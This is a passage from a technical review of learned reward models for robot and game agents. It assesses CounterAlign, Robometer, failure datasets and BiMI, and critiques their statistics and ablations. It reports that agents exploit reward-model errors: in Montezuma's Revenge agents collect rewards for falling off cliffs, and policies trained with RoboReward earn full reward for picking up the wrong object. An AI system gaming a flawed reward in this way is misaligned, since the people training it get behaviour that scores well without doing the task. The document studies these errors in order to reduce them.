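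For the two labelled kinds, they accept a replacement only if its similarity to the original lies inside a band. Below the band, the mismatch would be too easy to detect. Above it, the replacement might be correct. The similarity of two instructions doesn't depend on their wording:

$$S_l=\max_{(o',a')}\;S_o(o,o')\cdot S_a(a,a')$$

The maximum runs over all observations o′ and movements a′ recorded under the other instruction. S_o compares image features, and S_a multiplies together the cosine similarities of the two movements at each time step. A paraphrase should score high because its recordings show the same behaviour in the same kind of scene, which would keep it out of the negatives. Two different instructions that begin with the same reach should also score high while the robot is still reaching.

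The printed formula for S_a has a flaw. Two exactly opposite movements have a cosine of −1 at every step, and the product over an even number of steps is +1. Unless the code handles negative values separately, pushing and pulling could count as identical, and the filter would remove some of the most useful negatives.

The second discriminator's loss combines ordinary classification on the labelled pairs with the non-negative loss on the joint swaps:

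$$L_{\text{rel}}=\lambda L_{\text{PN}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{nnPU}}-\alpha_H H(D_{\text{rel}})$$

The weight λ balances the two. The last term rewards uncertain outputs, because without it the scores collapsed towards 0 and 1 and stopped being useful as rewards. The reward itself is

$$r=(1-w)\log D_{\text{adv}}+w\log D_{\text{rel}}$$

where D_adv is the first discriminator, D_rel the second, and w a weight between 0 and 1. The highest possible reward is 0. With w = 0.5, a movement that scores 0.8 and 0.9 gets −0.16. If the second score drops to 0.1 because the movement suits a different instruction, the reward drops to −1.26.

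A separate network, the critic, learns to predict future rewards. The policy then imitates the demonstrations again, with more weight on movements that the critic rates above average for their situation. Because the policy still imitates only recorded movements, it has less opportunity to exploit errors in the reward than a policy that learns by trial and error.

The first discriminator still labels the policy's movements as negatives even when they are good. Żołna and colleagues tried a similar extra discriminator on BabyAI. It compared the agent's attempts with the expert's without access to the instruction. They expected false negatives to do less harm there, because the main reward would remain informative. The same argument may apply to CounterAlign.

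### What the LIBERO-PRO ablation can support

The main test uses LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) built it because policies that succeeded over 90% of the time on the original LIBERO tasks had largely memorised them. One policy, told to pick up the salad dressing, made the same grasping motion even when the bottle was no longer there. LIBERO-PRO has four groups of tasks, and the tests in each group change the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction or the task itself.

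The position and task tests matter most here, because repeating a memorised movement is not enough to pass them. The table shows success rates as Kondoh and colleagues add each component. The last column is an average calculated from their results.

| Version | LIBERO-Goal, task changed | LIBERO-Object, positions changed | Average of all eight position and task tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 17% | 19% | 25.8% |
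| First discriminator only, no relabelling | 29% | 49% | 34.4% |
| Plus labelled swaps | 32% | 54% | 35.3% |
| Plus the entropy term | 41% | 63% | 38.4% |
| Plus unlabelled joint swaps | 47% | 47% | 39.0% |
| Plus relabelled data for the critic (full method) | 46% | 51% | 40.9% |

On the LIBERO-Goal task test, success rises at every step except the last. But each success rate comes from 100 trials, half the number in the official protocol described in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026). The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the rise from 41% to 47% could easily be chance. On the LIBERO-Object position test, the same unlabelled samples came with a fall from 63% to 47%, which is stronger evidence of harm than the LIBERO-Goal rise is of benefit.

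Averaging the eight tests reduces the standard error of a difference to about 2 points, so the 8.6-point gain from imitation to the first discriminator is clearly larger than chance. All the relabelling together adds another 6.5 points, which is also hard to explain by trial noise alone, although training the same version twice might also give different results. The unlabelled samples contribute 0.6 points, but across all 16 tests, including those for appearance and wording, adding them lowered the average from 64.1% to 63.7%.

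The ablation therefore supports the system as a whole but provides little evidence about positive-unlabelled learning. It also omits the most relevant comparison, between treating joint swaps as unlabelled and labelling them all as negatives. Kondoh and colleagues argue that labelling them all as negatives would distort the reward, but they only compare treating them as unlabelled with leaving them out.

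The full method also beat imitation on all four real-robot tasks, though with only ten trials per task. For example, it scored 85% against 60% on putting dishes in a rack. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with more varied training data, it completed an average of 4.03 tasks in a row out of five, against 3.93. The extra networks raise the number of parameters in training from 3.4 billion to 12.7 billion.

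### What each remedy has to know in advance

| Remedy | What it needs | If that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the highest-scoring attempts | An upper limit on the share of successes, and a model that already ranks them near the top | Successes stay among the negatives, or the most instructive failures disappear |
| Filter swaps by similarity | A measure of similarity and two cut-offs | Matching pairs become negatives, or near-misses disappear |
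| Treat doubtful pairs as unlabelled | The share of matches, and positives that resemble them | Successes lose reward, or failures gain it |

Discarding doubtful negatives is less sensitive to errors in the assumed success rate than positive-unlabelled learning is. If AGILE assumes that up to 75% of attempts succeed and only 30% do, it discards some good negatives but doesn't raise the scores of failures, as positive-unlabelled learning with η = 0.75 would. However, positive-unlabelled learning can still learn from a high-scoring trick that AGILE would discard, provided the trick doesn't look like a demonstration.

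Similarity filtering needs no estimate of the success rate, and its cut-offs can stay fixed as the policy improves because the recordings don't change. But it suits swaps better than the policy's own attempts. A gripper that closes a centimetre short of the handle makes almost the same movement as one that succeeds, so a similarity filter would remove the failure that the reward model should learn to recognise.

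No study in this line of work compares the three on the same robot task. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary classification. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counts methods that select reliable negatives as one branch of positive-unlabelled learning, alongside methods that reweight the loss. AGILE's filter fits the first description. No algorithm in the paper's benchmark performed best on every dataset and measure, and some early, simple ones did well.

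They also found that many papers had tuned their methods on validation data containing true negatives, which the methods are supposed to work without. One alternative is to measure how often a held-out positive outscores a random unlabelled example, which can be calculated without q. If the positives are representative, a model that does better on this measure also ranks true positives above true negatives more often. The measure could help in choosing between reward models, but not in setting a threshold for reward.

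A person could estimate q by judging a small sample of recent attempts. If 30 out of 100 are successes, q is probably within about nine percentage points of 0.3. The check also produces 70 confirmed failures, and Xu and Denil give a version of the loss that can use positives, negatives and unlabelled attempts together.

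## Recorded failures, and what reward models do without them

If a person or a simulator has judged the failures, nobody has to guess the policy's success rate. Recorded failures can also include events that swapping, rewriting and rewinding rarely produce, such as a lid knocking into a bowl on its way to the table. But they are slow and laborious to collect. A language model can generate thousands of bad answers in minutes, while a robot has to act out each failure in real time, and somebody has to judge it and put everything back.

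Tian and colleagues argue that the cost is justified. They mainly want laboratories and companies to stop discarding the failures that routine testing already produces and to publish them in a common format. In their view, failures that look like progress are the most useful. They support making failures with simulators and video-generating models only as a supplement, because simulated physics differs from real physics and misses rare events.

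### How far reward models agree with people

The evidence comes from RoboArena, a project in which several laboratories test robot policies on real arms. An evaluator chooses an instruction, and several policies attempt it from similar starting positions without the evaluator knowing which policy is which. The evaluator scores each attempt from 0 (failure) to 100 (success). For one pair of attempts, the evaluator also states which was better and why.

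Tian and colleagues took 723 of these tasks, with two to six attempts each, and checked whether three reward models ranked the attempts in the same order as the evaluators. The first, ReWiND, gets its negatives from altered or unrelated successes. The second, GVL, prompts a general-purpose model, here GPT-5, to score a video's frames in shuffled order. The third, Robo-Dopamine, is an image-and-text model fine-tuned to estimate progress, and it also received a picture of the finished task.

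On pick-and-place tasks, the models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to the low or mid 60s for turning objects and pouring, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools, such as erasing a whiteboard. The 47 tool-use tasks contain at most 705 pairs, so the 52% result is within the range that guessing would produce.

Tian and colleagues conclude that the models systematically reward bad behaviour too highly. The evidence for this comes from individual videos. The percentages alone can't show it, because adding 0.3 to every score would leave the order unchanged. In one video, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, and all three models still gave high rewards. In another, a robot spilled nuts beside a plate while the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

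RoboArena is also a hard test of ranking. Most of its attempts fail, as Liang and colleagues note, so many pairs probably compare two failures, one of which got a little further. A model could rank such pairs badly and still be fairly good at telling failure from success.

### Adding failures to the prompt

To find out whether failure data would help, Tian and colleagues added three kinds of information to GVL's prompt, which required no retraining:

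- **Descriptions:** a language model condensed the evaluators' comments on a task into a short list of typical failures.
- **Descriptions and images:** the prompt also contained frames from real failures.
- **Descriptions, images and rewards:** the prompt also gave a reward for each frame of a failed attempt.

RoboArena has no frame-by-frame rewards, so the researchers had GVL score each pair of attempts ten times. They kept the scores whose totals agreed with the evaluator's choice between the two videos, which was the only human input, and used the losing attempt's scores as the negative example.

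Descriptions alone made little difference. Adding images raised accuracy by about 8% on pick-and-place and on pushing and pulling, where failures tend to be obvious, such as grasping the wrong object. Images did not help with tool use, but adding the frame-by-frame rewards raised accuracy by about 10% on tool use and pouring. In one video, the robot dropped a wiper partway through the task, and GVL's reward fell sharply at that moment only when the prompt included frame-by-frame rewards.

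These results show that GPT-5 can use failures at a task to judge other attempts at it, but not that failures at one task help with another, which a general reward model needs. The measured gains may also be inflated. The paper describes removing the attempt that supplied Robo-Dopamine's goal picture from the test, but it mentions no such step for the failure examples. If some attempts served as both examples and test items, the prompt could have revealed the evaluators' preferences to the model.

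### Other explanations and remedies

Tian and colleagues argue that general footage of accidents is a poor substitute for robot failures that people have judged. They are replying to the objection that web data already includes plenty of accidents, so a lack of failures might not be the problem for models trained on it. Their experiment partly supports them, since GPT-5 gained little from a description of a failure until it also had images of one.

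Another possibility is that the models lack the right sensors. A camera doesn't register how hard a gripper squeezes or whether a cup has cracked. One reply is that people can judge these behaviours accurately without force or touch data. That is convincing for the lid and the nuts, where the fault is visible, but less so for a weak grip that hasn't slipped yet. Liang and colleagues say that their own model, Robometer, can't detect contact forces or grasp stability until they have a visible effect.

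Another proposal is to have the reward model estimate its own uncertainty and withhold reward in doubtful cases, so that nobody has to collect dangerous failures. Tian and colleagues object that successes alone can't show how often a model gives false positives, which are rewards given to failures. An uncertainty estimate might still reduce false positives, but nobody could measure by how much without failures to test on.

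The last alternative is to write the reward as a formal rule. Signal temporal logic, a language for conditions that change over time, can express a rule such as "the lid stays at least two centimetres from the bowl until it reaches the table". Such rules are precise and easy to debug, and they need no failure data. But somebody has to write one for every command, which led Bahdanau and colleagues to learn rewards instead. The robot also still has to locate the lid. Tian and colleagues expect formal and learned rewards to complement each other.

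### Using failures that nobody has scored

Laboratories that do keep recordings of failed attempts often label them only as failures. A progress model needs a number for every frame, and the rule t/T gives the wrong numbers for these recordings because it assumes steady progress to completion. If a robot carries a marker to a pen holder and then drops it, progress should rise and then fall, but the label doesn't record when or by how much.

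In *Adapt2Reward* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues used simple success and failure labels. They wanted to adapt a model trained on videos of people, which rarely show failures such as someone being unable to close a drawer. They worried that ordinary cross-entropy might train the model to score the successes in its small robot dataset highly and everything else low.

Yang and colleagues therefore sorted the failures at each task into groups of similar videos. For each group, they learned a failure prompt, which is a short sequence of vectors placed before the instruction. A successful video has to match the plain instruction "closing drawer" better than any version with a failure prompt, while a failed video has to match the version for its own group. The failure prompts work much like NegCLIP's rewritten captions, except that they are learned. Each group was intended to represent a cause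 of failure, but the grouping depends on visual features, so it could also separate videos by something irrelevant, such as the position of the arm.

Robometer, released in March 2026, uses failures in comparisons instead. Liang and colleagues pair an unscored failure with a success at the same instruction and label the failure as the worse video. They add this to the comparisons with other-task and rewound videos, and train the model on the sum of three losses:

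$$L=L_{\text{preference}}+L_{\text{progress}}+L_{\text{success}}$$

- **Preference:** the model receives both videos and predicts which better satisfies the instruction. Each video has eight frames, so length gives no clue.
- **Progress:** for each frame of the first video, the model spreads probability over ten levels between 0 and 1. The average is its progress score.
- **Success:** for each frame of the first video, the model predicts whether the task is complete.

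If the first video is an unscored failure, the progress loss is left out. Leaving it out also makes it possible to use recordings of successes that continue for an unpredictable time after the task is finished, which would otherwise give misleading progress targets. Liang and colleagues use several datasets with such recordings only for comparisons.

The reward is mainly the progress score, but nothing in the loss specifies what progress score an unscored failure should get. These failures can affect the progress score only through the layers that the three predictions share.

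A more conventional design computes a separate preference score for each video and compares the two scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It was much worse at ranking attempts on unfamiliar robot setups, with a rank correlation of 0.33 against 0.64. Liang and colleagues suggest that a network processing both videos together can compare them directly, which separate scores don't allow.

### How much the recorded failures add

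Robometer's training set, RBM-1M, contains 1,059,370 recordings from 21 kinds of robot or human body. Of these, 140,299 (13%) belong to collections that include failures. Nearly three quarters of that group come from simulators, so real robot failures are a very small part of the data.

The labels also vary in quality. RoboArena's scores come from people. In another collection, SOAR, a robot practised on its own while an image-and-text model judged the results. Some of SOAR's tasks were impossible, and others had begun before the recording started. Liang and colleagues filtered the collection with a second model, which rejected 45% of the attempts. For the simulator LIBERO, they made failures by replaying successful demonstrations with random noise added to each movement.

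Three versions of the model were trained to test what comparisons and failures contribute. The table gives Kendall's τ (the share of pairs of attempts ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order) and the average difference in final reward between successes and failures. The real-robot recordings come from unfamiliar scenes at three institutions, and the LIBERO-90 tasks were also new to the models.

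| Training | Real robots: τ | Real robots: reward gap | LIBERO-90: τ | LIBERO-90: reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress loss only | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Plus comparisons, but no recorded failures | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Plus recorded failures | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.31 means that about 66% of pairs are in the right order, 0.54 means 77%, and 0.64 means 82%. On real robots, comparisons built from successes alone therefore improved the ordering about twice as much as adding recorded failures did. The failures added more on LIBERO-90, but that test was easier for a model trained on them. Liang and colleagues made both the training and test failures by adding noise to demonstrations, so the model could learn what that noise looks like.

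A measure based only on successes would have shown almost none of this, because the correlation between reward and time in successful real-robot videos was nearly the same for the three versions (0.93, 0.95 and 0.94).

Liang and colleagues also left out one kind of comparison at a time. On real robots, τ fell from 0.64 to 0.59 without comparisons between better and worse attempts at the same task, to 0.56 without other-task videos, and to 0.48 without rewound videos. Synthetic failures contributed more than recorded ones, which fits poorly with the call for more bad data. But rewound videos have an advantage in this system because they come with a falling progress target for every frame, while most recorded failures have no target. The result may reflect how Robometer uses its failures as much as how useful they are.

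Robometer is still less accurate at comparing quality than at telling tasks apart. Given an instruction and two real-robot videos, it picked the better match in 97.6% of comparisons between different tasks, but in 82.5% of comparisons between better and worse attempts at the same task.

A further experiment suggests that a modest set of failures is most useful to a model that has already learned from a larger set. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned models on RoboFAC, a set of about 11,000 recordings of robot failures, corrections and successes. Qwen3-VL, the general-purpose model from which they built Robometer, reached a τ of only 0.10 after full fine-tuning. Robometer's τ was 0.44 before this fine-tuning and 0.80 after it.

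Better ranking also led to faster learning in a small test. Simulated arms learned to close a drawer and a microwave in fewer attempts when their rewards came from the version trained on failures than from either version without them. On a real arm, about 40 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards raised success at moving a bowl from a dish rack to the table from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% using the smaller RoboReward model. RoboReward often gave its top grade when the robot picked up the wrong object, and because the grade also decided when an attempt ended, those attempts stopped early with full reward. The two models differ in the amount of data and much else, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the recorded failures alone.

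### Which reward errors cost the policy more

Failure data helps to expose false-positive rewards, so its value depends partly on how much harm those rewards do. Huang and colleagues studied this harm in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, using agents that follow a list of instructions through Montezuma's Revenge, a maze called Minigrid and a survival game called Crafter. The reward was the similarity between an encoding of the instruction and an encoding of recent play.

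The reward models had been fine-tuned contrastively on matching pairs, and some versions did well on ordinary test pairs. In Crafter, 98% of the pairs one model accepted were real matches. But the models also gave high scores to recordings played backwards, to instructions with "do not" added, and to two-part tasks done in the wrong order or only half finished. During training, agents in Montezuma's Revenge collected rewards for falling off cliffs. Good results on recorded play were therefore a poor guide to the behaviour an agent would find when it searched for reward.

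An earlier experiment, in *A Reminder of its Brittleness* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2023), isolated the effect of such errors by replacing the learned reward model in Montezuma's Revenge with programmed rules that could read the game's internal state. The strictest rule rewarded only behaviour that fully matched an instruction, in the right order. A looser rule also gave half the reward for a partial match. The loosest also allowed the instructions to be followed in any order.

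Most of the agents also received a novelty bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. In the table, a higher learning score means the agent started winning sooner and won more often.

| Rewards besides the game's own | Learning score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| Full matches | 0.287 | 100% |
| Novelty bonus | 0.550 | 100% |
| Novelty bonus and full matches | 0.608 | 100% |
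| Novelty bonus and partial matches | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Novelty bonus and partial matches in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| Novelty bonus and a learned reward model | 0.069 | 16.7% |

Learning was much slower with rewards for partial matches than with the novelty bonus alone. When the reward ignored the order of the instructions, the agent kept trying to follow the last one, leaving through the door on the left, without first fetching the key. The learned reward model did about as badly as the loosest rule.

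The later paper reports the same figures for the programmed rules, so the two papers count as one experiment on this point. In it, Huang and colleagues treat the agent that received only a novelty bonus as if its reward model missed every success. On that reading, missing every success (0.550) did less harm than rewarding partial successes (0.183).

This interpretation depends on the novelty bonus, however. Without the bonus, an agent with no instruction rewards never reached the goal, while one rewarded for full matches always did. False negatives do little harm when something else leads the agent to the goal, but a robot with no other source of reward can't learn from a model that misses every success.

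A second test varied the error rate. One version of a perfect reward model lost x% of its rewards for completing subgoals, and another gave a one-time extra reward of 0.1 in each of x% of irrelevant states. The extra rewards lowered the final score more, but the same percentage can mean very different numbers of errors. In a hypothetical game with 10 subgoals worth 1 each and 10,000 other states, a 10% error rate removes one reward in the first version and adds 1,000 in the second. Those 1,000 are worth 100 in total, ten times the value of all the subgoals. The test is realistic in that there are usually many more ways to fail than to succeed, but it doesn't show that a single false positive does more harm than a single false negative.

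Huang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They treat the reward model as an estimate h(s) of how valuable a state s is, and use an existing result about agents that learn with the help of such estimates. The loss caused by errors in h is at most

$$(1-\beta)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\sum_{t\ge1}(\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big[V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\big[h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big]\right)$$

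Here γ is the discount factor, and β ranges from 0 (full reliance on h) to 1 (no reliance). V* is the true value of a state under the best policy π*, and Ṽ* is the best achievable value when the extra rewards are included. The first sum grows when h is too low along the path of π*, and the second grows when h is too high along the path of the learner's policy π. If h is consistently cautious, the second sum is never positive, so the first alone limits the loss.

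The asymmetry arises because the two sums run over different paths. Unlike an underestimate, an overestimate leads the learner to visit the overestimated states more often, so the error counts for more.

In these games, when the only real reward is 1 for reaching the goal, no policy can fall short of the best one by more than 1. The paper's further claim that false positives increase the loss without an upper bound is therefore too strong here. The proof shows that false positives remove a guarantee, but not how much harm they do in practice.

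### Paying once, and only for high scores

Huang and colleagues' remedy, BiMI, accepts more false-negative rewards to get fewer false positives. With R(b, l) again as the reward model's score, the reward is

$$r=\max\big(\mathbf 1[R(b,l)\ge\hat q]-f(l),\;0\big)$$

The term in square brackets is 1 if the score reaches the threshold q̂ and 0 otherwise. The researchers set q̂ so that about 90% of known matching pairs reach it. The agent gets the reward once and then moves to the next instruction, whereas the older reward models kept rewarding similar behaviour until the total reached a cap.

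The frequency f(l) is instruction l's share of detections in the previous round of training. If 60% of detections were for "climb the ladder", detecting that instruction gives a reward of only 0.4, while detecting one that accounted for 5% gives 0.95. A model that detects ladder-climbing everywhere therefore loses much of its influence.

The table gives results for a reward model that judges single frames. The scores summarise success on each game's subtasks and can be compared only within a column.

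| Extra rewards | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Original instruction reward | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Novelty bonus and original instruction reward | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Novelty bonus and BiMI | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

BiMI improves greatly on the original instruction reward in Minigrid. A stricter test is to compare it with agents that receive no instruction reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, BiMI with the novelty bonus clearly beats the bonus alone. In Minigrid, the combination is only about two points ahead, roughly the size of the variation between runs, and in Crafter it is far behind.

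Crafter is a poor fit for the method. An agent has to drink and eat repeatedly to survive, and f(l) reduces the reward for whatever it does often. The instructions also describe a fixed route to finding a diamond and don't cover what to do when a zombie attacks. The researchers acknowledge that these instructions hindered the agent, so some of the loss in Crafter is probably due to them and not to errors in the reward.

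The threshold q̂ is set from matching pairs alone, so it controls how many successes pass but not how many failures do. Recorded failures could expose this weakness. In Crafter, two reward models with thresholds set this way each accepted about 97% of the true matches in a test set. However, 98% of the pairs accepted by one model were real matches, compared with only 21% for the other. Huang and colleagues could tell the two apart because their test set contained mismatches, which supports Tian and colleagues' objection to relying on uncertainty estimates without failures.

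### Whether early false positives can help

Bahdanau and colleagues, by contrast, suspected that early false positives helped AGILE's policy. With the same basic learning algorithm, the policy learned the grid-world task more easily from the learned reward than from the true one. But no version of the experiment removed only the early false positives, so their explanation is only a hypothesis.

AGILE's results are compatible with Huang and colleagues' if lasting errors do more harm than temporary ones. In the programmed Montezuma tests, a partial match earned the same reward at the end of training as at the start, whereas AGILE kept updating its reward model as the policy learned.

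Where the errors occur might also matter. A reward for putting the red circle near the blue square keeps the agent close to the goal, whereas a reward for falling off a cliff does not. But rewards for partial matches slowed learning in Montezuma's Revenge, even though partial matches are often close to the goal. Staying close to the goal doesn't seem to be enough if the mistaken reward never goes away.

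Task difficulty may also matter. In an easier room of the same game, Huang and colleagues found that agents with instruction rewards learned faster than those with only the novelty bonus, although programmed false positives still did considerable harm. In AGILE's small grid, an agent rewarded for a near miss has little distance left to explore.

A direct test would be to reward the Montezuma agent for partial matches early in training, then switch to full matches. If early leniency helps, this agent should learn faster than one rewarded for full matches throughout. For now, the Montezuma results are the better guide for models like Robometer and RoboReward, which stay fixed while the policy trains. If the robot discovers a false positive early, it will keep earning reward for it until someone adds the failure to the data and retrains the model.
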